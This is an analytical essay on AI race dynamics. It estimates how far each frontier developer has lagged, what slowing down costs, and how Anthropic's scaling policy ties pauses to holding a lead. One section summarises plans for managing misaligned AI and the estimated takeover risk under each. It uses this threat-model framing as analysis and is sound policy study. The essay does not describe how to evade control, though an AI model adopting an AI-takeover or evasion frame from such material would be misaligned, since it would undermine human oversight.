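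ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, so the two companies had matched each other on monitoring but not on the pace of development.

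Monitoring could still help companies keep to an agreed pace later. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an evaluator who tracks unreleased models would shorten the period in which a company can speed up undetected. This would work only if rivals learned enough from the evaluator to tell whether a company had complied.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits might make development safer, but in Gan's model they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

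The pauses of 2026 provide no clear case of a rival slowing down in response. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training over the summer because of incidents with their own models, and Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced one.

A company can't match a pause that it hears about weeks later, and it has little reason to match one that its rival had to make anyway. The pauses were also short, so a competitor that wanted to match an 11-day stop would have had to decide almost immediately, without knowing how long the stop would last.

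### Would a joint slowdown protect the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that calls for restraint are self-interested. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. If every developer slows down equally, their ranking stays the same, which suits the leaders. A rule that also bound smaller developers would make it harder for them to catch up.

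The models partly support this objection. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, pacing raises the firms' own expected profits. Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually mean less danger, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. Jensen and colleagues find that a single developer with an overwhelming advantage can take the most care. A company could cite any of these results to argue for less competition, whatever its real motive.

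None of the three weighs the lower risk against what customers would lose through higher prices or slower improvement. Gan's coordinated pace is likewise the best pace for developers, which he distinguishes from the best pace for society. Society's best pace could be slower than that, because a catastrophe would also harm people outside the industry, or faster, because those people miss out on benefits when development slows.

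A joint slowdown could still let followers catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it draws level with the leader, and only the leader gives anything up. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would work similarly, because smaller developers could keep catching up until they reached it. The current leaders would lose their lead under such a rule, so their willingness to accept it would be better evidence of their motives than their support for pacing in general.

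## What has happened to AI developers that fell behind?

Every developer now at the frontier has spent time behind it. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, compared with a year for GPT-4.

The leading model changed more often than the leading company. Of the 17 models that have held the lead in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI replaced its own model in the lead eight times. It led for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 taking first place in June 2026.

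Some of these changes involve tiny margins. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the earlier edition of the index and 0.8 points ahead in the September edition. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted longer.

No company other than OpenAI has led since GPT-4 came out. xAI came closest in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 0.6 points less than OpenAI's o3-pro. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, and the gap grew to 3.1 points.

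### How far behind has each company been?

A forum author's calculation from early 2026 gives a range of lags for each company. It fits one straight line to the frontier since April 2024, rising about 15 ECI points a year, and finds the date when that line reached the company's best score. The lag is the time since that date, and is negative if the company was ahead of the line.

The last column of the table updates the figures to August 2026 using a simpler rule, which measures the time since a rival first released a model that scored higher than the company's best. The lags given below for individual companies follow the same rule and are illustrative calculations from Epoch's September scores.

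| Company | Shortest lag in months | Longest lag in months | Lag on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 5.3 |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) | 6.2 |
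| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) | 5.3 |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) | 19.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 6.2 |

Google's lag was longest just before a release in May 2024 and shortest just after it, so the longest lags include the wait for a new model.

One person produced the forum figures, and a single line smooths over the jump in the frontier when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The smoothing matters most for companies with low scores. By the simpler rule, Meta was 17.5 months behind at the end of February 2026, two months less than in the table. The index may also overrate Meta's older models and Mistral's, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

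### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google was behind in products more than in the underlying research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA. Google did not release LaMDA to the general public, partly because the model could give false or offensive answers.

The models Google did release in 2023 were also weaker. The largest version of PaLM 2, released in May, scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4, although the 90% interval for PaLM 2's score is 21 points wide. Google had merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April.

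In May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first Google model in Epoch's data to beat the original GPT-4. Google's measured lag later fell from 14 months to just over one. The 14-month figure is probably too high, because Epoch's table has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger model that Google released in February.

Google caught up in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on one index for 16 days. A Chinese developer also caught up that month. The timing helped both developers because the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. By January 2026, Google's best model was close behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on a different index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in...*.

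Google paid for this two-year recovery with advertising revenue instead of asking investors for money, which few companies could have done. It also designs its own AI chips, and it regained expertise by rehiring Noam Shazeer in 2024. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecaster's ranking of five American developers, put Google first for compute and data.

Google fell behind again in 2026, when it went nearly six months without improving on Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but the Gemini 4 models returned it to the lead. In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). In November, PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scoring 65. GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place,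 according to Artificial Analysis (2026), leaving Carbon third at best. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was only slightly better than Carbon but came out just eight days later, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Meta was almost level with the leaders when it released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. Llama 4 Maverick was already 6.8 months behind when it came out in April 2025.

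Meta fell behind without slowing down in absolute terms. Between those two models, it gained 4.1 points in 8.4 months, or 5.8 points a year, almost exactly the frontier's pace before reasoning models. But its rivals had moved on to reasoning models, and Maverick was not one. Judging by the growth in its lag, Meta progressed 67% more slowly than the frontier in those months.

FutureSearch called Llama 4 "a bust". Epoch's table lists no further Meta model for a year, and Meta's lag grew by a month every month, reaching 18.8 months on 7 April 2026. Meta probably did not fall behind for lack of resources. FutureSearch ranked it second of five developers for data and third for compute, but last for the quality of its models. It ranked Anthropic last for data and compute but first for models.

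Meta responded by rebuilding its AI division. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, and its advertising business could cover both the investment and the pay.

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scored 152.6, nearly 20 points more than Maverick. Its release cut Meta's lag from 18.8 months to 4.6. That drop overstates Meta's progress, because most of the 18.8 months had built up between the two releases. Measured on each model's release day, the lag fell from 6.8 months to 4.6 in a year, so Meta progressed about 18% faster than the frontier.

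If Meta's own research was otherwise as fast as its rivals', the fall from 6.8 to 4.6 months in one year implies a catch-up rate, k, of about 0.4, close to the 0.5 assumed in the earlier examples. This estimate is rough because it is based on two models and counts the effect of new staff and chips as copying. In January 2025, DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models that Meta could copy.

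The recovery had stalled by the summer. Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, was 5.9 months behind, slightly more than the first version had been. Users notice the difference less than the index suggests. Muse Spark 1.3 was ninth in Arena's October ranking, 31 points below Gemini 4 Argon. On Arena's scale, that gap means users would prefer the Google model in about 54% of direct comparisons. In November Meta released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks that works alongside a larger one. Developers can sell this kind of model even if they don't have the best one.

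### How xAI nearly caught up

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale. The table shows how far behind xAI's main models were when they came out.

| Model | Release date in Epoch's data | ECI | Best ECI at the time | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 | 3.0 |
| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 139.1 | 144.6 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 2.8 |
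| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.2 |

The gap shrank from 5.9 points to 0.6 within seven months. The lag in months barely changed, because o3 had already passed Grok 4's score in April and the frontier rose very little after that. Grok 3 also looks later than it was, because Epoch uses a date after February 2025, when xAI gave subscribers access.

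xAI caught up with the help of an enormous amount of compute. FutureSearch describes its Colossus data centre as having 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and reports that the company raised $20 billion in early 2026. By Epoch's speculative estimates, Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. If those estimates are even roughly right, xAI paid far more than OpenAI for a model that was almost as good.

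After Grok 4, xAI's lag grew by 3.4 months in the 13 months to Grok 4.6, which corresponds to a slowdown of 26%. Measured against Epoch's trend line, the slowdown was about 40%. xAI's late start can't explain this second lag, because the company had already overcome that disadvantage. FutureSearch ranked xAI second for compute but last for talent and for using AI in its own research. This ranking is consistent with the later decline but doesn't prove what caused it.

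In late November 2026, thezvi suggested in *AI #196* that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, should probably give up and "serve the compute". A developer that owns valuable chips can still profit by renting them to rivals if its own models fall behind. The rental income would make leaving the race less costly for SpaceX, but the chips would strengthen its competitors.

xAI still does well in some fields. Its Grok 4.7 tied for the highest score in a comparison of cybersecurity results published in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored much lower overall, but both had declined some of the tasks. The leaders' own restrictions can therefore put a follower ahead on a particular test.

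### Mistral's long lag

Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. So many people left Meta for Mistral that SemiAnalysis refers to a "Mistral exodus". In July 2024, Mistral Large 2 was 3.5 months behind the frontier. By the release of Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, the lag had reached 16.3 months.

Of the five companies described here, Mistral is the best example of a persistently lower rate of progress. Its lag behind the frontier grew by 12.8 months in 21 months, a slowdown of about 61%. It released models throughout and gained 8.5 points a year, which was faster than the frontier advanced before reasoning models but slower than it advanced afterwards. The true slowdown may have been smaller, because Epoch AI's table has no score for Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. Mistral was still further behind than the leading Chinese developers, whose lag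 averaged seven months in Epoch AI's data.

Mistral still attracted investors when its best model on the index was about a year behind. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a €1.7 billion investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Being based in Europe probably helped, since some governments and companies there want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. Those customers care less about Mistral's lag behind OpenAI than about whether another European company has a better model.

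In October 2026 Mistral launched Large 4, with about a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis scored it 38 and called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, is less than a third the size of Large 4. Another, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $0.13 per task in the tests, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at its list price.

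Epoch's September data do not include Mistral's Large 4, but its ECI score can be roughly estimated from the Artificial Analysis index, where it falls between the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 36, and Kimi K3, at 44. Those two models have ECI scores of 155.2 and 157.3, so Large 4 might score about 155.7. GPT-5.3 Codex was the first model to pass that level, in February 2026. That would put Mistral about eight months behind, compared with 22 months just before the launch.

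The estimate is uncertain because the two indexes use different tests and only two models were used to convert one into the other. But even if it is several months too low, Mistral recovered much of the ground it had lost. It had new money to spend on chips and more than a year of published research on reasoning models to learn from, though how much each contributed is unknown. Mistral said it had not finished post-training, so the final model may be better.

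### Why Inflection left the race

Inflection AI gave up when its lag was much shorter than the longest lags of Meta and Mistral. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the company in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It made a chatbot called Pi, and in June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

On 7 March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which it claimed came within 6% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Epoch's table has no score for the model, so this claim is the only basis for estimating the lag. If the claim was accurate, Inflection was close to the frontier, because although GPT-4 was almost a year old, Claude 3 Opus had overtaken it on the index only a week earlier.

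Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's staff followed them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and what remained of the company shifted to serving business customers.

A lack of revenue and funding explains Inflection's decline better than a failed model or slow progress does. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but earned little, while OpenAI and Google offered chatbots to far more people. Inflection would have needed several more rounds of funding to train competitive models, and it had no parent company to pay for the training. A developer can therefore run out of funding while it is only slightly behind technically, if investors don't expect it to turn capability into revenue.

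Other start-ups soon made similar deals. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and several other staff of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. In August Google rehired Shazeer through an agreement with Character.AI. In each case, a larger company that wanted to catch up hired people who had been trying to compete with it.

### Which cases are missing?

Developers that give up are easy to overlook. Of the 16 lead developers in Epoch AI's table with models released in 2023, nine, including Stability AI, Salesforce and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, have none from 2026. Some of the nine still make models, and many were never near the frontier. Epoch focuses on models that might be at the frontier and requires at least four benchmark results, so a developer that falls far enough behind can disappear from the data. An average lag calculated from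 the remaining companies will be too low.

The recoveries also depended on unusual amounts of money. Google and Meta could pay for theirs with advertising revenue, while xAI had Musk's ability to raise billions. Anthropic and OpenAI have large revenues but no wealthy parent company, and neither has yet had to recover from a lag as long as Meta's. Recovery may therefore be harder for them than it was for Google and Meta.

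None of the five companies fell behind because it chose to put safety first for several years. Google's caution with LaMDA comes closest, but that was a decision about a product, and Google continued its research. A developer that slows down deliberately might recover more easily than Meta did, because it could keep a working team and return to its former pace when it chose. But it would have to persuade investors and staff to accept a lag it could have avoided.

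Anthropic made a smaller choice of this kind in 2022. It had trained an early version of Claude by that summer but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company, while Anthropic waited until March 2023 to launch Claude. Claude 3 Opus led the index within a year of that launch. Anthropic still reached the frontier, but it may have lost much of the consumer market because of the delay.

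## How large a slowdown changes a developer's strategic standing?

As Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude suggests, a slowdown can damage one part of a developer's position and leave the rest intact, so it helps to apply four separate tests:

- Customers: do they still choose its models?
- Funding: can it raise money for the next generation of compute?
- Safety lead: is it far enough ahead to spend time on safety before its rivals catch up?
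- Automated research: will AI take over its research before, at about the same time as, or after its rivals'?

No one has published a lag at which a developer fails any of these tests, so the thresholds here are rough judgements from the available evidence.

### When would customers and investors leave?

In August 2026 OpenAI was about two months behind Anthropic on the ECI and had annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. DeepSeek was about six months behind, and its last known revenue was below $1 billion, as was that of every other specialist developer outside the top two. Customers probably leave in large numbers once a developer is somewhere between two and six months behind, and four months is a reasonable guess. The lag could be longer, because DeepSeek's low prices and free model weights also hold down its revenue.

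Customers can only buy what a developer has released, so a delayed release counts against its competitive standing even if its research continues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei admitting that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly over those months, because the models it kept selling were never far behind the best.

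On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its newest public models date from 9 November. Recent leads have lasted a median of about seven weeks, so a rival would probably overtake those models around the end of December. Anthropic's public models would then fall further behind until the pause ended.

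Funding depends on what investors expect, so a developer's lag doesn't predict it well. Inflection stopped competing when it was close to the frontier, while Mistral raised €1.7 billion when it was about a year behind. But that is a small fraction of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. None of the companies in the previous section raised tens of billions while six months behind without a wealthy founder or parent company. Six months is therefore the threshold for funding, though it is the least certain of the four thresholds.

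Investors seem to tolerate much shorter delays. Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Investors still put $81 billion into the offering. On 30 November Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, and the shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

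The rise is weak evidence that investors approved. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Anthropic was also at or near the frontier, and investors might react less favorably to the same announcement from a company already six months behind.

### How much of a lead does safety work need?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes what people worried about AI with unintended goals could do with different amounts of political support. The plans differ mainly in who acts and how much time they have.

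| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | a limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost no one | almost none |

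Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his judgements, so they show how much he thinks time is worth but don't establish how dangerous AI is. Plan C ends with the company handing further safety research to AI systems that it has had only months to check.

The threshold for the safety lead is two months, the shortest lead in Plan C. A developer that starts three months ahead no longer meets it after losing one month.

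A company following Plan C would use up its lead much faster than one that slows down by 10%. At a 10% slowdown, a lead of two to nine months lasts 20 to 90 months. At 50%, it lasts 4 to 18 months, and if the company stops altogether, it lasts two to nine months.

Today's leads are at the bottom of this range. WPXI cites Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single company could therefore carry out only a short version of Plan C. Plan B needs a longer lead than the United States usually has over China, so the US government would have to slow China down as well as its own companies.

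### How late is too late for automated research?

A short lag matters more for strategic standing than in the market, because rivals whose research is automated could pull away quickly. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic, time horizons would double in a little over two months. A developer two months behind would then have about half its rivals' time horizon when they automated their research. A lag of two months or more therefore counts as arriving "after" them, though this threshold would shrink if progress sped up further.

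METR's investigation also suggests how much help from AI a lagging developer would miss. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People judge their own productivity poorly, but the direction of the change is plausible. Public releases would not reveal such an advantage, because the models behind it stay inside the company.

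### Which slowdowns put which tests at risk?

The next table combines these thresholds with the lag equations from earlier sections. It gives the ground a developer loses to its rivals, in months, when its lag tends to close (f − k = −0.5), stays steady (0) or reinforces itself (+0.5). All the figures are illustrative. The letters mark the tests at risk:

- S: safety lead, after losing one month of a three-month lead
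- R: automated research, at two months
- C: customers, at four months
- F: funding, at six months

| Slowdown | Closing, 1 year | Steady, 1 year | Self-reinforcing, 1 year | Closing, 3 years | Steady, 3 years | Self-reinforcing, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 S | 4.2 SRC |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 S | 1.6 S | 1.9 S | 3.6 SR | 8.4 SRCF |
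| 25% | 2.4 SR | 3.0 SR | 3.9 SR | 4.7 SRC | 9.0 SRCF | 21 SRCF |
| 50% | 4.7 SRC | 6.0 SRCF | 7.8 SRCF | 9.3 SRCF | 18 SRCF | 31 SRCF |

R, C and F assume that the developer started level with its rivals. In the steady case, a developer that started three months ahead could lose three months more than one that started level before failing any of them. In the two largest results, the developer stops improving before the end of the third year, and its lag then grows by a month every month.

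A 1% slowdown puts none of the four tests at risk within three years, while a 50% slowdown puts at least three at risk within one year. Between those rates, the result depends heavily on whether a lag tends to close or reinforces itself. Three years at 5% puts none of the tests at risk in the first case and three in the second. No one has measured f or k, so a developer planning a long 5% or 10% slowdown can't be sure which column applies to it.

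The thresholds matter less than this uncertainty, but they still change some results. If customers left once a developer was three months behind, instead of four, the developer would risk losing them within three years at a steady 10% slowdown and within one year at 25%.

### A developer with a three-month lead

Suppose a developer is three months ahead, runs 10% slow, and has rivals that will automate their research in two years. The table compares its position at that point with where it would have been at full speed. As before, the rivals do research at the developer's original speed.

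| How the lag behaves | Position after two years at full speed | Position after two years at a 10% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | 1.1 months ahead | 0.4 months behind |
| Steady | 3.0 months ahead | 0.6 months ahead |
| Self-reinforcing | 8.2 months ahead | 4.0 months ahead |

In the steady case, the developer needs another 21 months of progress at its rivals' pace. At nine-tenths of that pace, this takes:

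(24 − 3) / 0.9 = 23.3 months

The slowed developer automates its research about three weeks before its rivals. It stays ahead throughout, so it probably keeps its customers and investors. But after only ten months its lead falls below two months, and by the end it has almost no time to stop and check its models.

If the lag tends to close, rivals overtake the developer after about 19 months but are still less than two weeks ahead at the end. If the lag reinforces itself, the developer passes all four tests, because its early advantage grows faster than the slowdown reduces it.

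The date at which research is automated matters as much as the size of the slowdown. If automated research is one year away, the developer in the steady case reaches it two months before its rivals, which is just enough time for the shortest version of Plan C. If it is three years away, the developer reaches it three weeks after them. Both dates are plausible. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put automated research less than a year away.

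### Should a developer save its lead for the end?

The same developer could instead work at full speed for 21 months, reach the point of automated research, and then stop for three months while its rivals caught up. In the steady case, stopping would use up its whole three-month lead, more than the 2.4 months it would lose by working slowly for two years. But the entire pause would come when its models were most dangerous.

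The case for saving the lead is that safety researchers learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones. They can test the actual models, see how they fail, and use more capable AI to help. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists this among the reasons people give for not slowing down early. On this view, a developer should get as close to dangerous AI as it can and then stop.

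But a lead may not last. If rivals can copy the leader, a three-month lead shrinks to 1.1 months in two years even if the leader runs at full speed. A developer that runs 10% slower over those two years loses 2.4 months of its own progress, but it ends up only 1.5 months behind where it would have been at full speed, because it can copy too. If lags instead reinforce themselves, the same slowdown leaves it 4.1 months behind where it would have been. Early safety work that slows a developer therefore does much less harm to its later position if lags shrink over time than if they grow.

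Some security work also takes too long to leave until the end. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, built restricted computing clusters, and begun to replace outside software with its own. It could hardly have done all this during a three-month stop. A developer that waits may also miss the right time to stop, because companies are unsure how close they are to it.

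How a developer uses its lead also matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to compare Anthropic's delay to a single pretraining run with a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

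| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model | Equivalent slowdown over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | under 0.5% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | 2% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 8% |

The first row gives the delay to dangerous capabilities, and the other two give the delay to fully automated AI research. The last column is an illustrative conversion. A six-week delay has such a small effect in the model because all other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model at the time when AI contributes most to research. The shorter wait would also delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and the longer one would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months.

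### The lead condition in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's own rules include a version of "stop near the end". Before February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the commitment to delay depend on competitors. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed.

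In the first, Anthropic is in the lead. Two things must be true:

- It has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model. In Version 3.0, this meant one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". The appendix doesn't specify how many months that is.

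The second situation arises when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

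The reason, according to the policy's introduction, is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added in February that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which is that under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a damaging pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

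Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people believe it would pause alone under some conditions. He adds that it had always been free to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the lead condition and says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It also redefines the threshold, which Anthropic now crosses if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

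The first half of the lead condition may already hold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The company does not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain.

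The second half is much harder to satisfy. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom have clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow. The obligation no longer holds if Anthropic is unsure about its rivals' progress or if its lead shrinks. In the steady example above, a developer that ran 10% slow would arrive three weeks ahead, which is too short a lead for the condition to apply. A developer that slows down early could therefore lose its obligation to stop later, when stopping might matter most.

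### Is even a small slowdown too much?

One position is that even a small slowdown would set a careful developer back too far. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic makes a similar argument about countries. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it hopes that democracies will secure a commanding lead over China by then and avoid a neck-and-neck race.

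The argument is most persuasive when research is close to accelerating by itself. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, a developer slowed by only 1% had rivals about 1.5 times as capable as itself near the end. If slowing down appeals mainly to careful developers, the least careful ones would gain that advantage.

A small slowdown usually sets a developer back too little to change its strategic standing. A developer slowed by 1% for three years falls less than a month behind, even when the lag reinforces itself. A single release can change a developer's lag by more than that. Grace suggests that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they expect any feedback loop to lead to an explosion and any disadvantage to lead to defeat.

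Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that this works less powerfully for a company that isn't leading, but still works to some extent. The case against small slowdowns is stronger when they last longer. If lags reinforce themselves, a 5% slowdown weakens a developer's position more over three years than over four months. A developer has good reason to avoid a long slowdown if it expects that whichever company automates its research first will keep its advantage.

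### Do companies exaggerate the cost of slowing down?

Others think that modest slowdowns do little harm to a company's position and that companies exaggerate the sacrifice. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 during the autumn when it was calling for restraint, and that it delayed only a training run nobody outside the company could see. Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial", but in Lifland's model it sets the company back two or three days.

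Grace concludes from historical cases that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and many medical treatments. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. However, most of these restraints applied to whole industries, so no company lost ground to a competitor by observing them.

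Lifland's two-to-three-day estimate also covers only part of what Anthropic has given up, because the model run behind it didn't include staff reassignments. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

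If the six-week delay had stopped all progress, it would have used up almost half of a three-month lead, but smaller-scale research continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. The time lost is therefore somewhere between a few days and six weeks, which is too wide a range to tell which side is right. Outsiders can't narrow it, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training, and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready.

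Several modest slowdowns can also add up. Anthropic's pretraining delay came after interruptions to its training work in spring and summer. Each slowdown was small enough to justify, but a developer that slowed down this often could lose a short lead within a couple of years.

### Should a careful developer let others overtake it?

A third group argues that companies should not be trying to protect their standing. On this view, a company that believes its next model could cause a catastrophe should stop, even if a rival then takes the lead. Grace argues in economic terms that a machine likely to destroy its maker has no value to its maker, so no commercial pressure can justify building it.

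A careful company at the frontier can also make others less careful. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic's presence puts some pressure on OpenAI to rush. Even a company indifferent to catastrophe would want to delay a release to fix bugs and security flaws, but it is less likely to wait when a competitor might release first.

One objection to slowing down is that the company that moves ahead may be more reckless. A developer that falls far behind could also lose the customers, money and models that make its safety research useful. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four ways to reduce the danger, though he calls the idea highly controversial and says many of his readers assume it does more harm than good.

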